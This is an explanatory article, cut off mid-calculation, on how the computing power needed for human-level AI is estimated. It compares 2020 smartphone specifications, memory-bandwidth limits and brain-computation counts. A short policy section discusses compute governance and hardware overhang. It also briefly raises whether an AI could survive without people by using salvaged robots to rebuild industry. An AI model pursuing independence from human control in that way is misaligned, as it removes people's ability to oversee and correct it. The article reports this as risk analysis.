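# Could a 2020 Smartphone Run a Human-Level AI? How Hardware Requirements for Intelligence Are Estimated, and Why the Estimates Disagree

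## What it would mean for a phone to run a human-level AI

Human-level AI is a system that can do the intellectual work a capable human can, including learning unfamiliar tasks. Its hardware requirement is the processing power and memory needed to run it. Researchers do not agree that any existing system qualifies, so they estimate the requirement indirectly, mostly by counting the human brain's operations or by scaling up from working AI systems. One claim is that an ordinary smartphone from about 2020 is powerful enough and lacks only the right program.

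Published estimates of the computing power required differ by a factor of more than ten billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that a superintelligent programmer could probably fit a human-equivalent mind onto a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. Steve Byrnes quotes that remark in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) and gives 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 is enough. The median forecast for *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (2019), a question on the prediction site Metaculus, is much higher at 1.6×10¹⁷ operations per second, about 16,000 times the peak speed of a good 2020 phone.

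The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* ranks some familiar machines and offers guesses about which could run a dangerously capable AI. FLOP/s means floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) per second.

| Machine | FLOP/s | Memory | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer | 2.5×10⁴ | 64 KB | Almost certainly not |
| Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer | 1.6×10⁸ | 8 MB | Probably not, at least by accident |
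| Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's computer | 1.35×10¹⁰ | 4 GB | Unknown |
| Watson, IBM's machine of 2011 | 8×10¹³ | 16 TB | Probably, with current or near-term techniques |
| A top-ten supercomputer | 6×10¹⁶ | 1,000 TB | Almost certainly |

These are one writer's guesses, made on varying grounds. The Commodore fails because a vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit into its memory uncompressed. The Cray-1 looks too small because programmers have had that much power on their desks since the late 1990s and nobody has built a human-level AI with it. Watson qualifies because it could have trained LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, in under a year. The supercomputer qualifies because it has three times the brain's processing power, by one estimate. A 2020 phone falls into the undecided gap and is hard to place within it, because its peak speed of roughly 10¹³ operations per second is within a factor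 of ten of Watson's, while its 8 GB of memory is much closer to the Raspberry Pi's.

### Three readings of the claim

Part of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The statement that a phone could run a human-level AI has at least three readings:

- The possible-program reading: among all the programs that would fit on the phone, at least one would reach human level, whether or not anyone ever writes it.
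- The findable-program reading: people could discover such a program with the time, money and computers they are likely to have.
- The current-methods reading: today's approach, the neural networks behind language models, would reach human level on the phone once engineers had made it more efficient.

If current methods are enough to produce the program, then people can find it, and if people can find it, it exists. The converses don't follow, because the program might exist without people being able to find it, and finding it might require new methods. Yudkowsky's claim about a 286, for instance, concerns only what is possible, since he imagines a superintelligence writing the code.

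Old video games show how the same evidence can support the possible-program reading but not the current-methods one. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz (million cycles per second). That is good evidence that a modest PC could play its games, and in the 1990s 25-megahertz PCs did, using programs that imitated the console loosely and needed patches for particular games. But in 2011, a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful imitation struggled to run it in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had 120 times the clock speed. Byrnes, who tells this story, adds that a program simulating old games transistor by transistor could not run Pong, a game from 1972, in real time on the fastest computer of 2011. Someone in 1995 who knew only the faithful method would have wrongly concluded that a 25-megahertz PC could not play Super Nintendo games, because it could not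 run that method.

In arguments about AI, the brain takes the place of the console. If the brain does its work with a certain number of operations per second, then a computer that can perform that many could presumably do the same work under some program. A language model may need more operations than the brain to do that work. The people who wrote console emulators could also take a console apart and test every chip, but nobody has a comparable description of the brain. The analogy therefore lends little support to the reading in which people could find such a program.

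A program small enough to run on a phone might still take a data centre to discover. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the history of AI algorithms and concluded that the largest advances needed a great deal of computing power to develop and validate. Researchers could not simply work them out on small models and scale them up. Byrnes expects more from small groups because people run many more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. He thinks a start-up or university team might find a method that improves much faster with scale. The XLab finding is evidence against his view only to the extent that the next big advance resembles earlier ones.

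### Compute, memory and bandwidth

Three properties of a computer matter here. Compute is the number of operations it can perform per second. Memory, measured in bytes, holds the program and data the computer is working on. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the processor can fetch from memory. The round working figures for a good 2020 phone are a peak of 10¹³ low-precision operations per second (10¹² FLOP/s for general-purpose work), 8 GB of memory and 40 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

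Language models illustrate the difference between these quantities. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the length of a short word. It stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. Models often have billions or trillions of these, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Some models use only a share of their parameters for any one token, called the active parameters. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) applies a standard rule of thumb that running a model takes two operations per parameter per token.

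A model with 4 billion parameters, all active and stored at one byte each, needs 8 billion operations per token, so the phone's peak compute would allow 1,250 tokens per second. But the processor also has to fetch all 4 GB of parameters for each token, and at 40 GB/s it can do that only ten times per second, which leaves more than 99% of its compute unused.

Many comparisons between phones and brains look at compute alone. In 2015 the technology entrepreneur and writer Vivek Wadhwa, drawing on the futurist Ray Kurzweil, forecast that phones would match the brain's computing power at about the time of the iPhone 11, which Apple released in 2019. Whether he was right depends on the figure used for the brain. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* reports one estimate in which Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2×10¹⁶, a figure he thought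 might be too high. The phone assumed here falls short of that by a factor of 2,000. The blog post *Pocket brains* (2018) used figures of 3.68×10¹⁶ for simulating a brain and 5×10¹² for the neural-network hardware in a 2018 iPhone, a shortfall of a factor of 7,360. Doubling every eighteen months would close that gap in January 2038, but according to the post, chips probably can't keep doubling that long, because transistors would shrink to the size of atoms while one brain still needed eight phones.

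Wadhwa's forecast would be correct if the figure for the brain were a few thousand times lower, and neuroscience does not determine that figure precisely. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long study of the question, advises pessimism about how robust any such estimate is. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017, last updated in May 2020) defines human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations per second as a brain at a similar cost, and gives a 30% chance that it already existed. Wadhwa's forecast and this definition could both be met without anyone having a human-level AI program to run.

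### Ability, speed and other terms of the question

An estimate is hard to interpret unless its author says which human abilities the machine must have. Byrnes sets a high standard, an AI that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He thinks a very large language model with some additions might satisfy a Metaculus question on human-parity AI but still be a whole paradigm away from meeting his standard. In his Metaculus question on FLOPS, Anthony Aguirre (2019) accepts a full emulation of a brain, an AI that passes a strong Turing test (a demanding test of humanlike conversation), or a system that reaches parity with human intelligence.

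A looser standard can make the claim almost trivial. The forum post *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* reports that nearly any computer from the past decade with 4 GB of memory can run a language model that seems at least as smart as a ten-year-old. That is an informal impression, and conversation may be a poor guide to other abilities. In a late 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagined a language model that could hold its own in debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky replied that it could do this by paraphrasing arguments it had read, without being able to do science. AI systems have improved a great deal since, but unevenly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.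 Because such a system is above human level on some tests and below it on others, any single figure for "human level" depends on which tests are chosen.

The definition must also specify a speed. Given enough memory and time, a slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, but if it runs a thousand times slower than a person, it takes about six weeks to do an hour's thinking. Aguirre's question requires a speed comparable to a human's, and Byrnes gives one set of odds for full human speed and another for at least a fifth of it. The amount of computation per answer also varies. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have recently improved performance a lot by letting models generate intermediate steps before they reply. If a hard problem takes 10,000 tokens of such steps, a phone producing ten tokens per second needs about 17 minutes before it can answer.

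The claim about phones concerns running an AI, which means using a finished system. Training, the computation that produces the system in the first place, is far larger. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the difference in economic terms, with training as a one-time fixed cost and running as a cost that recurs with every use. The usual estimate for training is six operations per parameter per training token. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses this rule and assumes 36 trillion training tokens for some of the models it compares. For a model with 4 billion parameters that comes to

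6 × (4×10⁹) × (3.6×10¹³) ≈ 8.6×10²³ operations,

or some 2,700 years of the phone's peak output. The same phone could hold the finished model in memory and run it at a readable pace.

The gap between the computation needed to train an AI and to run it may be specific to current methods. Byrnes points out that a person who becomes a competent engineer by age 20 has used about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of engineering work takes. For AI, he cites Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who estimates the same ratio at several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference. If one phone could run a human-level AI at human speed and the ratio were 20, training it would take only 20 phone-years.

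Finally, the phone has to run the AI on its own hardware. Any phone with an internet connection can already display answers from an AI in a data centre, but that doesn't show what the phone itself can compute. It is less clear whether the phone should be allowed to look things up. Human experts use libraries, and a phone that could fetch facts on demand would need to store fewer of them, so an estimate of the memory requirement should state whether it allows this.

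### Why the answer matters

Much of the interest comes from people who hope to govern AI by controlling chips. Ngo told Yudkowsky that tracking and constraining compute looked like one promising way to influence how human-level AI develops. Byrnes argues that this is more plausible if the AI needs a cluster of thousands of high-end processors than if it fits on one gaming PC. If it fits on a phone, regulators would have to deal with billions of devices that people already own. People can also link small computers into a large one, which makes control harder still. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests setting any legal limit about a thousand times below the level believed to be dangerous.

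Byrnes thinks absolute hardware requirements matter, despite the objection that whoever owns the largest computers will always have the smartest AI and can keep small operators in check. Engineering a pandemic takes a certain level of ability, regardless of how capable others are, and he doubts that the owners of the largest computers would use them to protect everyone else.

A second concern is hardware overhang, in which existing hardware exceeds what human-level AI needs and only the program is missing. LessWrong's *Computing overhang* explains that once someone found the program, they could copy it onto countless existing machines. The article cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 from better hardware and 43,000 from better algorithms. This single benchmark from outside AI shows how large software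 gains can be, but it doesn't predict the gains for AI. One argument for building AI sooner is that the overhang will grow with the world's stock of chips. Byrnes thinks this argument is weak if a gaming PC can run human-level AI, because the overhang would already exist.

Some sceptics expect human-level AI never to matter because running it would take impossible amounts of computing power and electricity. Byrnes replies that in 2023 a customer could rent eight A100s, powerful data-centre chips, for under $10 an hour, and that an AI as capable as John von Neumann at that price would transform the world even if his own estimate were ten times too low. He also argues that the hardware requirement affects whether an AI could survive without people. A few salvaged robots might rebuild an industrial base if each needed one processor to control it, but could hardly do so if each needed 10,000.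 All of this requires that someone be able to find a suitable program, not just that one exists.

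## Measuring what a 2020 smartphone can do

Manufacturers and independent reviewers have published figures for 2020 smartphones. Two flagship models from that year are a reasonable basis for a reference phone: Apple's iPhone 12, with the A14 chip, and Samsung's Galaxy S20, in the version with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 865 chip.

A phone's main chip combines several processors. The central processor (CPU) runs ordinary programs. The graphics processor (GPU) performs the same calculation on many numbers at once, which suits images and neural networks. Both chips also have a neural processor, which specialises in the multiplications and additions inside neural networks. Flash storage keeps files when the power is off, but the chip reads it much more slowly than it reads memory.

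| | iPhone 12 | Galaxy S20 | Reference phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural processor, peak low-precision operations/s | 1.1×10¹³ | about 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| The same, sustained | | | 5×10¹² (assumed) |
| GPU, peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 7.5×10¹¹ | 1.2×10¹² | 10¹² |
| Memory installed | 4 GB (Pro: 6 GB) | 12 GB (LTE version: 8 GB) | 8 GB |
| Memory free for an AI | | | 5 GB (assumed) |
| Memory bandwidth | about 34 GB/s (inferred) | 44 GB/s | 40 GB/s |
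| Flash storage | 64 to 256 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB, read at 2 GB/s |
| Battery energy | 10.8 Wh | 15.4 Wh | 15 Wh |
| Sustained power | 3.9 W (Pro) | 3.9 W (Ultra) | 4 W |

The reference phone keeps its provisional figures of 10¹³ operations per second, 10¹² FLOP/s, 8 GB of memory and 40 GB/s of memory bandwidth. However, the first two are peak rates, and an AI could not use all of the memory, so the corrected version lists sustained compute and free memory separately.

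### Where the figures come from

Apple (2020) advertised 11 trillion operations per second for the A14's neural processor. For the Snapdragon 865, sources disagree about which processors the figure of 15 trillion covers. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 870 5G Mobile Platform Product Brief* gives up to 15 trillion for the Hexagon 698, a neural processor that the 865 also contains. But the hardware reviewer Andrei Frumusanu (2019), in *Qualcomm Announces Snapdragon 865 and 765(G)*, lists 15 trillion as the total for the CPU, GPU and neural processor. Qualcomm itself includes the CPU and GPU in the AI hardware of the closely related 865+.

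Frumusanu estimates that the tensor units, the part of the neural processor built for matrix arithmetic, account for roughly 10 trillion. Simple algebra gives a similar answer. The previous chip's total was 7 trillion, and Qualcomm quadrupled the tensor units while changing the rest only a little. If the old tensor units did x trillion operations per second and the rest stayed the same, then

4x + (7 − x) = 15,

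so x is about 2.7 and the new tensor units do about 10.7 trillion.

For the GPUs, the calculation starts from the number of arithmetic units and their clock speed. CPU-Monkey's *Apple A14*, a page in an online database of chips, lists 256 units running at 1.46 GHz. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, which count as two operations:

256 × 2 × (1.46×10⁹) ≈ 7.5×10¹¹ FLOP/s.

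The Snapdragon's GPU is somewhat faster. Frumusanu calculated about 1.2×10¹² FLOP/s by assuming a 600 MHz clock, but the actual clock speed was 587 MHz.

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory connection carries per transfer multiplied by the number of transfers per second. The Snapdragon has four 16-bit channels, so it carries 8 bytes at once. With the S20's LPDDR5 memory, it makes 5.5 billion transfers per second, giving 44 GB/s. The iPhone 12 uses an older type of memory, LPDDR4X. CPU-Monkey's *Qualcomm Snapdragon 865* lists 34.1 GB/s for the Snapdragon with this older memory, and the iPhone would match that if its connection is as wide and as fast.

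Installed memory varies more between the two phones. Samsung's *Galaxy S20 Specifications* lists 12 GB for the 5G version and 8 GB for the LTE version. Qualcomm sold the 865 only with a 5G modem, so the Snapdragon S20 should be the 12 GB phone. *The iPhone 12 & 12 Pro Review* (Frumusanu, 2020) lists 4 GB for the iPhone 12 and 6 GB for the Pro models. The reference phone's 8 GB is therefore a middle value, twice what the standard iPhone 12 has.

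Notebookcheck lists the larger S20 Ultra with UFS 3.0 flash storage, which reads long files at roughly 2 GB/s. The iPhone's battery holds 2,815 milliamp-hours and the Samsung's holds 4,000. Multiplying these capacities by a typical phone battery voltage of about 3.85 volts gives the energies in the table.

### Why the headline number misleads

The 10¹³ figure counts low-precision operations, which are not FLOP/s in the usual sense. Neural processors typically multiply 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. An unqualified FLOP/s figure for a GPU normally refers to operations on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. Circuits that multiply small integers are much smaller and use much less energy, so designers can fit many more of them on a chip.

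The right figure depends on the program. A trained neural network usually still works when its numbers are coarsely rounded, so the low-precision figure applies. A program that needs accurate decimals, as a detailed simulation of a nerve cell's voltage might, could be limited to the GPU's 10¹² FLOP/s. Comparing the phone's low-precision figure with a requirement stated in 32-bit FLOP/s would overstate what the phone can do by about a factor of ten.

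Lower precision doesn't automatically make a program faster either. In a test uploaded by a user of the benchmarking program Geekbench (2025), an iPhone 12's GPU classified 65.6 images per second with 32-bit numbers, 63.8 with 16-bit numbers, and 57.5 with numbers compressed further. CPU-Monkey lists the GPU's peak rate as twice as high with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, so the results suggest that something other than arithmetic was limiting the program's speed. This was a single run on the GPU, and it doesn't show how fast the neural processor is.

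Peak rates also depend on dense matrix arithmetic, the multiplication of large, full tables of numbers in a regular order. The chip can then fetch a number once, use it many times and keep nearly all its multipliers busy. If a program jumps around in memory or does only a few operations on each number, most of the multipliers sit idle. In another user's Geekbench run, the A14's GPU reached 38.7 billion FLOP/s, about 5% of its listed peak, on a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies.

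### Heat and sustained speed

A phone has no fan, so it has to slow down once its case gets hot. Frumusanu ran a graphics test called Basemark on an iPhone 12 Pro for 30 minutes, until the phone's temperature settled, and its performance fell by 45%. In another test, Aztec High, the frame rate fell by 24% as the phone heated up, from 37.4 frames per second to 28.4, and power use fell by 30%, from 5.57 watts to 3.91. The phone therefore rendered slightly more frames per unit of energy when hot.

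The Galaxy S20 Ultra's results depended on its chip, which was the Snapdragon 865 in some markets and Samsung's own Exynos 990 in others. *The Samsung Galaxy S20+, S20 Ultra Exynos & Snapdragon Review* (Frumusanu, 2020) found that performance on Basemark fell to 78% of its peak on the Snapdragon version and to 31% on the Exynos version. The two versions had almost the same peak speed, so comparing only their peaks would have missed this difference.

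He threw out the result of one test, 3DMark, in which the Snapdragon phone didn't slow down at all and grew so hot that the test eventually crashed. He suspected that the phone's software detected the benchmark and lifted the usual limits, though he could not prove it.

The power figures also need some caution. AnandTech's *GPU Performance*, part of its review of the 2021 iPhones, gives higher peak power for the A14 than the site first published, because reviewers could measure only the power entering the phone from outside. It describes the sustained figures as more reliable. The article also compares two 2021 phones with the same chip, the Snapdragon 888. The Galaxy S21 Ultra settled at about 3.5 watts, while Xiaomi's Mi 11 Ultra ran at 5 to 6 watts and got much hotter. Sustained performance therefore depends on the phone's case and its maker's temperature limit as well as on the chip.

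All of these tests used graphics, and a neural processor might slow down by a different amount. Halving the peak to 5×10¹² operations per second is a rough allowance for this slowdown, based on the Snapdragon and iPhone results. At 4 watts, the reference phone's 15 watt-hour battery would last just under four hours.

### Memory left for the AI

One program can never use the full 8 GB. The iPhone 12 in the Geekbench image test reported 3.60 GB of its nominal 4 GB, and the operating system and any background apps also have to fit into that. The 5 GB allowed for the AI on the reference phone is an assumption, and it leaves 3 GB for everything else. A manufacturer could probably free more by designing a phone around a single AI.

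Five gigabytes can hold 10 billion parameters at 4 bits (half a byte) each, 5 billion at 8 bits, or 2.5 billion at 16 bits. These are upper limits, because an AI also needs room for its working data, such as a language model's record of the conversation so far.

### The bandwidth limit

A language model's active parameters have to come from main memory again for every token, because the processor's own small, fast memory, called cache, can't hold billions of them. The Snapdragon 865's system-level cache is 3 MB, for example. This sets a ceiling on speed:

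tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

Take a model with 3 billion parameters, all active and stored at 4 bits each. It reads

(3×10⁹) × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 GB per token,

so at 40 GB/s the phone can produce at most

40 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 27 tokens per second.

The ceiling would be 29 tokens per second with the Snapdragon's 44 GB/s and about 23 with the 34 GB/s inferred for the iPhone. Real programs are slower because they also read their working data and rarely achieve the full bandwidth. At the full 27 tokens per second and 4 watts, one battery charge would yield at most about 360,000 tokens.

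Storing parameters in fewer bits raises the phone's maximum speed. With the same 3 billion parameters at 8 bits, it could produce at most about 13 tokens per second. Qualcomm advertised hardware compression that could cut the bandwidth its tensor units need by up to 50%, which would double the maximum speed in the best case. Parameters already stored in 4 bits would probably compress less.

A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token also runs faster. If it had 8 billion parameters but used 1 billion per token, then at 4 bits it would read 0.5 GB per token and could reach 80 tokens per second. It would still need 4 GB of memory, because the next token might use any of the parameters.

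### Which limit applies

To find out what limits a task, check first whether its data fit into memory. If they do, compare the time needed for the arithmetic with the time needed to fetch the data:

- arithmetic time = operations ÷ operations per second
- fetching time = bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth

A well-written program can compute while it fetches data from memory, so the task takes at least as long as the slower of the two. For each token, the 3-billion-parameter model needs 6 billion operations, two per parameter, which take 1.2 milliseconds at the sustained rate of 5×10¹² operations per second. Fetching the 1.5 GB of weights takes 37.5 milliseconds, about 30 times as long. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and a neural processor ten times faster would not help.

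The same comparison can be made for any task by counting the operations it needs per byte fetched from memory. At peak, the reference phone can do 10¹³ ÷ (4×10¹⁰) = 250 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, or 125 at the sustained rate. Bandwidth limits tasks that need fewer operations per byte than the phone can do, and arithmetic limits tasks that need more. Writing a token with 4-bit parameters takes only four operations per byte, so bandwidth limits it.

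When reading a long question, the model can process many tokens together, using each parameter for all of them before fetching the next. For 1,000 tokens, it does about 4,000 operations per byte fetched, so arithmetic becomes the limit. The phone could read the question in about 1.2 seconds at its sustained rate, but it would need at least 37 seconds to write a reply of the same length.

Memory capacity limits speed when a model is too large to fit. A model with 20 billion parameters, all active, occupies 10 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Even if the phone kept half of it in memory, it would have to read the other 5 GB from flash for every token, which takes 2.5 seconds at 2 GB/s. A reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 40 minutes.

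### The phone beside larger processors

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for gaming PCs that Nvidia released in 2022, and the A100 is a data-centre chip it introduced in 2020. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for both, with the 80 GB version of the A100. Nvidia also advertises low-precision figures twice those in the table, but these apply only to matrices in which half the numbers are zero in a set pattern.

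| | Reference phone | RTX 4090 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak low-precision operations/s | 10¹³ | 6.6×10¹⁴ | 6.2×10¹⁴ |
| Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 10¹² | 8.3×10¹³ | 2.0×10¹³ |
| Memory | 8 GB | 24 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 40 GB/s | 1,008 GB/s | 2,039 GB/s |
| Power | 4 W sustained | 450 W | 400 W |
| Operations per byte above which arithmetic is the limit | 250 | 655 | 306 |
| Token ceiling, 3 billion 4-bit parameters | 27/s | 672/s | 1,359/s |

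The A100 has about 60 times the phone's peak low-precision compute, 50 times its memory bandwidth and 10 times its memory, but uses 100 times the power. The RTX 4090 has slightly more low-precision compute than the A100 but half its memory bandwidth, so it would generate text for a single user about half as fast.

The token ceilings are for a single conversation. A data centre can serve many users at once, fetching each parameter once and using it for all of them, just as the phone uses each parameter for many tokens when it processes a long question. An A100 can then use far more of its arithmetic capacity and produce many more tokens in total than the table shows. A phone with one owner usually processes only one conversation at a time.

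Fifty phones would together match the A100's memory bandwidth, and their combined 400 GB of installed memory would exceed its 80 GB, but data would move slowly between them. Samsung lists a maximum Wi-Fi speed of 1.2 gigabits per second for the S20, or 0.15 GB/s, which is less than 1/250 of the speed at which the reference phone reads its own memory. A program spread across many phones would therefore need parts that seldom exchange much data.

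## Counting the brain's operations from its neurons and synapses

One way to estimate the computing power needed for human-level intellectual work is to count the human brain's working parts and multiply by the number of operations per second a computer would need to imitate each one. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calls this the mechanistic method. Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the study, finds it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough. The lower figure matches the reference phone's peak speed, and the upper one is 10,000 times as high.

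### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre called an axon that sends them. The axon splits at its end into many terminals. Each terminal meets another cell at a junction called a synapse, usually on one of that cell's dendrites.

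A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and incoming signals push that voltage up or down. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and it rises in a brief jump called a spike. The spike travels down the axon to the terminals, where it can release chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross the gap at the synapse and open channels in the receiving cell, which changes that cell's voltage. The expected size of the change is the synapse's weight. Weights shift with experience, and many researchers treat those shifts as the main way the brain learns.

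A full physical description of a neuron would include a great deal more. Carlsmith looks only at signals between cells. What goes on inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the neuron sends, so a model that produces the right outputs from the inputs can leave the rest out. He divides the total into four parts:

operations per second = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signalling.

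He argues that the first three make up most of the total.

### Spikes arriving at synapses

The cost of synaptic transmission is a product of three quantities.

| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | Counts in tissue, scaled up |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | Recordings in animals and the brain's energy supply |
| Operations per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 | Judgement about what a model must include |
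| Operations per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | |

Researchers know the number of neurons to within about 10%. Synapses are harder to count because they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, show up only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. The usual estimate is 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Multiplying that by a round 100 billion neurons gives the range in the table.

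A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings in living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second. These recordings may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

The brain's energy supply provides a separate check on firing rates, since every spike uses energy. Peter Lennie, a neuroscientist, calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per second. When he chose values that all understated the energy a spike uses, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith gives this argument the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The experts he consulted tended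 to use 1 to 10, and if the true average were 10, the top of his range for the brain's computation would rise to 10¹⁸ operations per second.

The number of operations per spike depends on how much detail the model needs, so nobody can measure it. In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is one addition. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this, so the phone's low-precision speed is the right one to compare.

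Real synapses are more complicated. Their channels open and close over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations per spike to reproduce that response. Synapses are also unreliable, and the chance that a spike releases any neurotransmitter at a given site ranges from under 10% to over 90%. A program could imitate this with a random number, which takes little computation, unless the brain controls the randomness in some elaborate way. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers that an open question. The high figure of 100 includes Sarpeshkar's 40 and a margin for anything else that matters.

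The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. Some simulators instead update every synapse at every time step. At 1,000 steps per second, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes. This difference in method alone explains much of the gap between Carlsmith's range and some higher estimates.

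### Deciding when to fire

The estimate also has to include the computation that determines, from each neuron's inputs, whether it fires. Neuroscientists have many models of this step, and Carlsmith calculates how much computation three common ones would require for 100 billion neurons.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron | Whole brain, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 every 10 ms | 10¹³ |
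| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 every 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks ions crossing the membrane | 120 every 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |

Neurons account for a significant share of the computation, even though synapses outnumber them by at least 1,000 to one, because these models update every neuron at every time step, whether or not it fires. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the study, suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate all its spikes at once, which would lower the figures in the table.

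Experiments give some support to the simpler models. When researchers injected a fluctuating current into the cell bodies of living neurons in a dish, simple models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. Another study used a similarly simple model to predict how cells in the retina respond to a film of natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of 80% with the real responses, close to the 85% to 90% correlation between the cells' own responses to repeated showings of the film.

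These results are limited because injecting current into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, and a neuron in a dish may behave differently from one in a working brain. No one knows how accurate a prediction has to be, either. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting a conversation from statistics about common sounds and turn-taking. Such predictions could succeed on many measures without producing a meaningful sentence.

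Exact detail is sometimes unnecessary. In the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, a circuit of about 30 neurons produces the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce much the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological machinery also keeps transitions between rhythms smooth, which most computer models fail to do.

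He concludes that a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron is probably more than the task requires, and uses the computation it needs, 10¹⁷, as his high figure for firing decisions. His low figure, 10¹³, assumes simple threshold units.

### The cost of learning

A system that can learn unfamiliar tasks also needs operations for learning. Neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, so Carlsmith looks at how many operations known methods would need. In Hebbian learning, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects. Each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 operations. Gradient descent, the method behind most artificial neural networks, roughly doubles the operations needed to run a network, and three of the experts favoured allowing about that much for learning. A more elaborate model, which gives each synapse several variables that change at different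 speeds, might multiply the operations needed by 2 to 30.

Many of the physical changes involved in learning happen too rarely to add many operations. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry synapses, appeared or vanished over two weeks. By Lennie's figures, more than half of the cortex's energy goes on ordinary signalling. If computation were proportional to energy use, which is a loose assumption, learning could at most double the number of operations needed for signalling alone.

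If learning doubles the operations needed for both synaptic transmission and firing decisions, the total is 4×10¹³ to 4×10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith rounds heavily and keeps 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as the range for everything together. The factor of four is small compared with the width of the range, but it determines whether a phone with a peak speed of exactly 10¹³ reaches the low end.

### Reasons the figure might be higher

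Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions. In simple models, dendrites are wires that carry signals to the cell body. Real dendrites can combine signals non-linearly, so that two inputs together have a different effect from the sum of each alone. They can also produce their own spikes. In one set of measurements in living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies.

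The branching shape of dendrites may limit how much this adds. Dario Amodei, another adviser to the study, pointed out that a tree can't have more branching points than inputs. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up and applying one non-linear step of 10 operations takes 1,010 operations. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own non-linear step before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. Even with one non-linear step per input, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

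This argument works only if the program processes every input at every time step. If it processes only incoming spikes, a neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one operation. Updating 100 dendritic branches every millisecond would add at least 100 operations. The saving from ignoring silent synapses would largely disappear, unless the program could also ignore inactive branches.

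The best-known evidence for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who released a first version of their paper in 2019 and published it in 2021. They started with a detailed physical simulation of one pyramidal cell from the cortex, fed it random inputs and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. To do this accurately they needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer. Carlsmith calculates its cost from the 1,278 synaptic inputs and a window of 35 time steps:

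- first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps
- remaining six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

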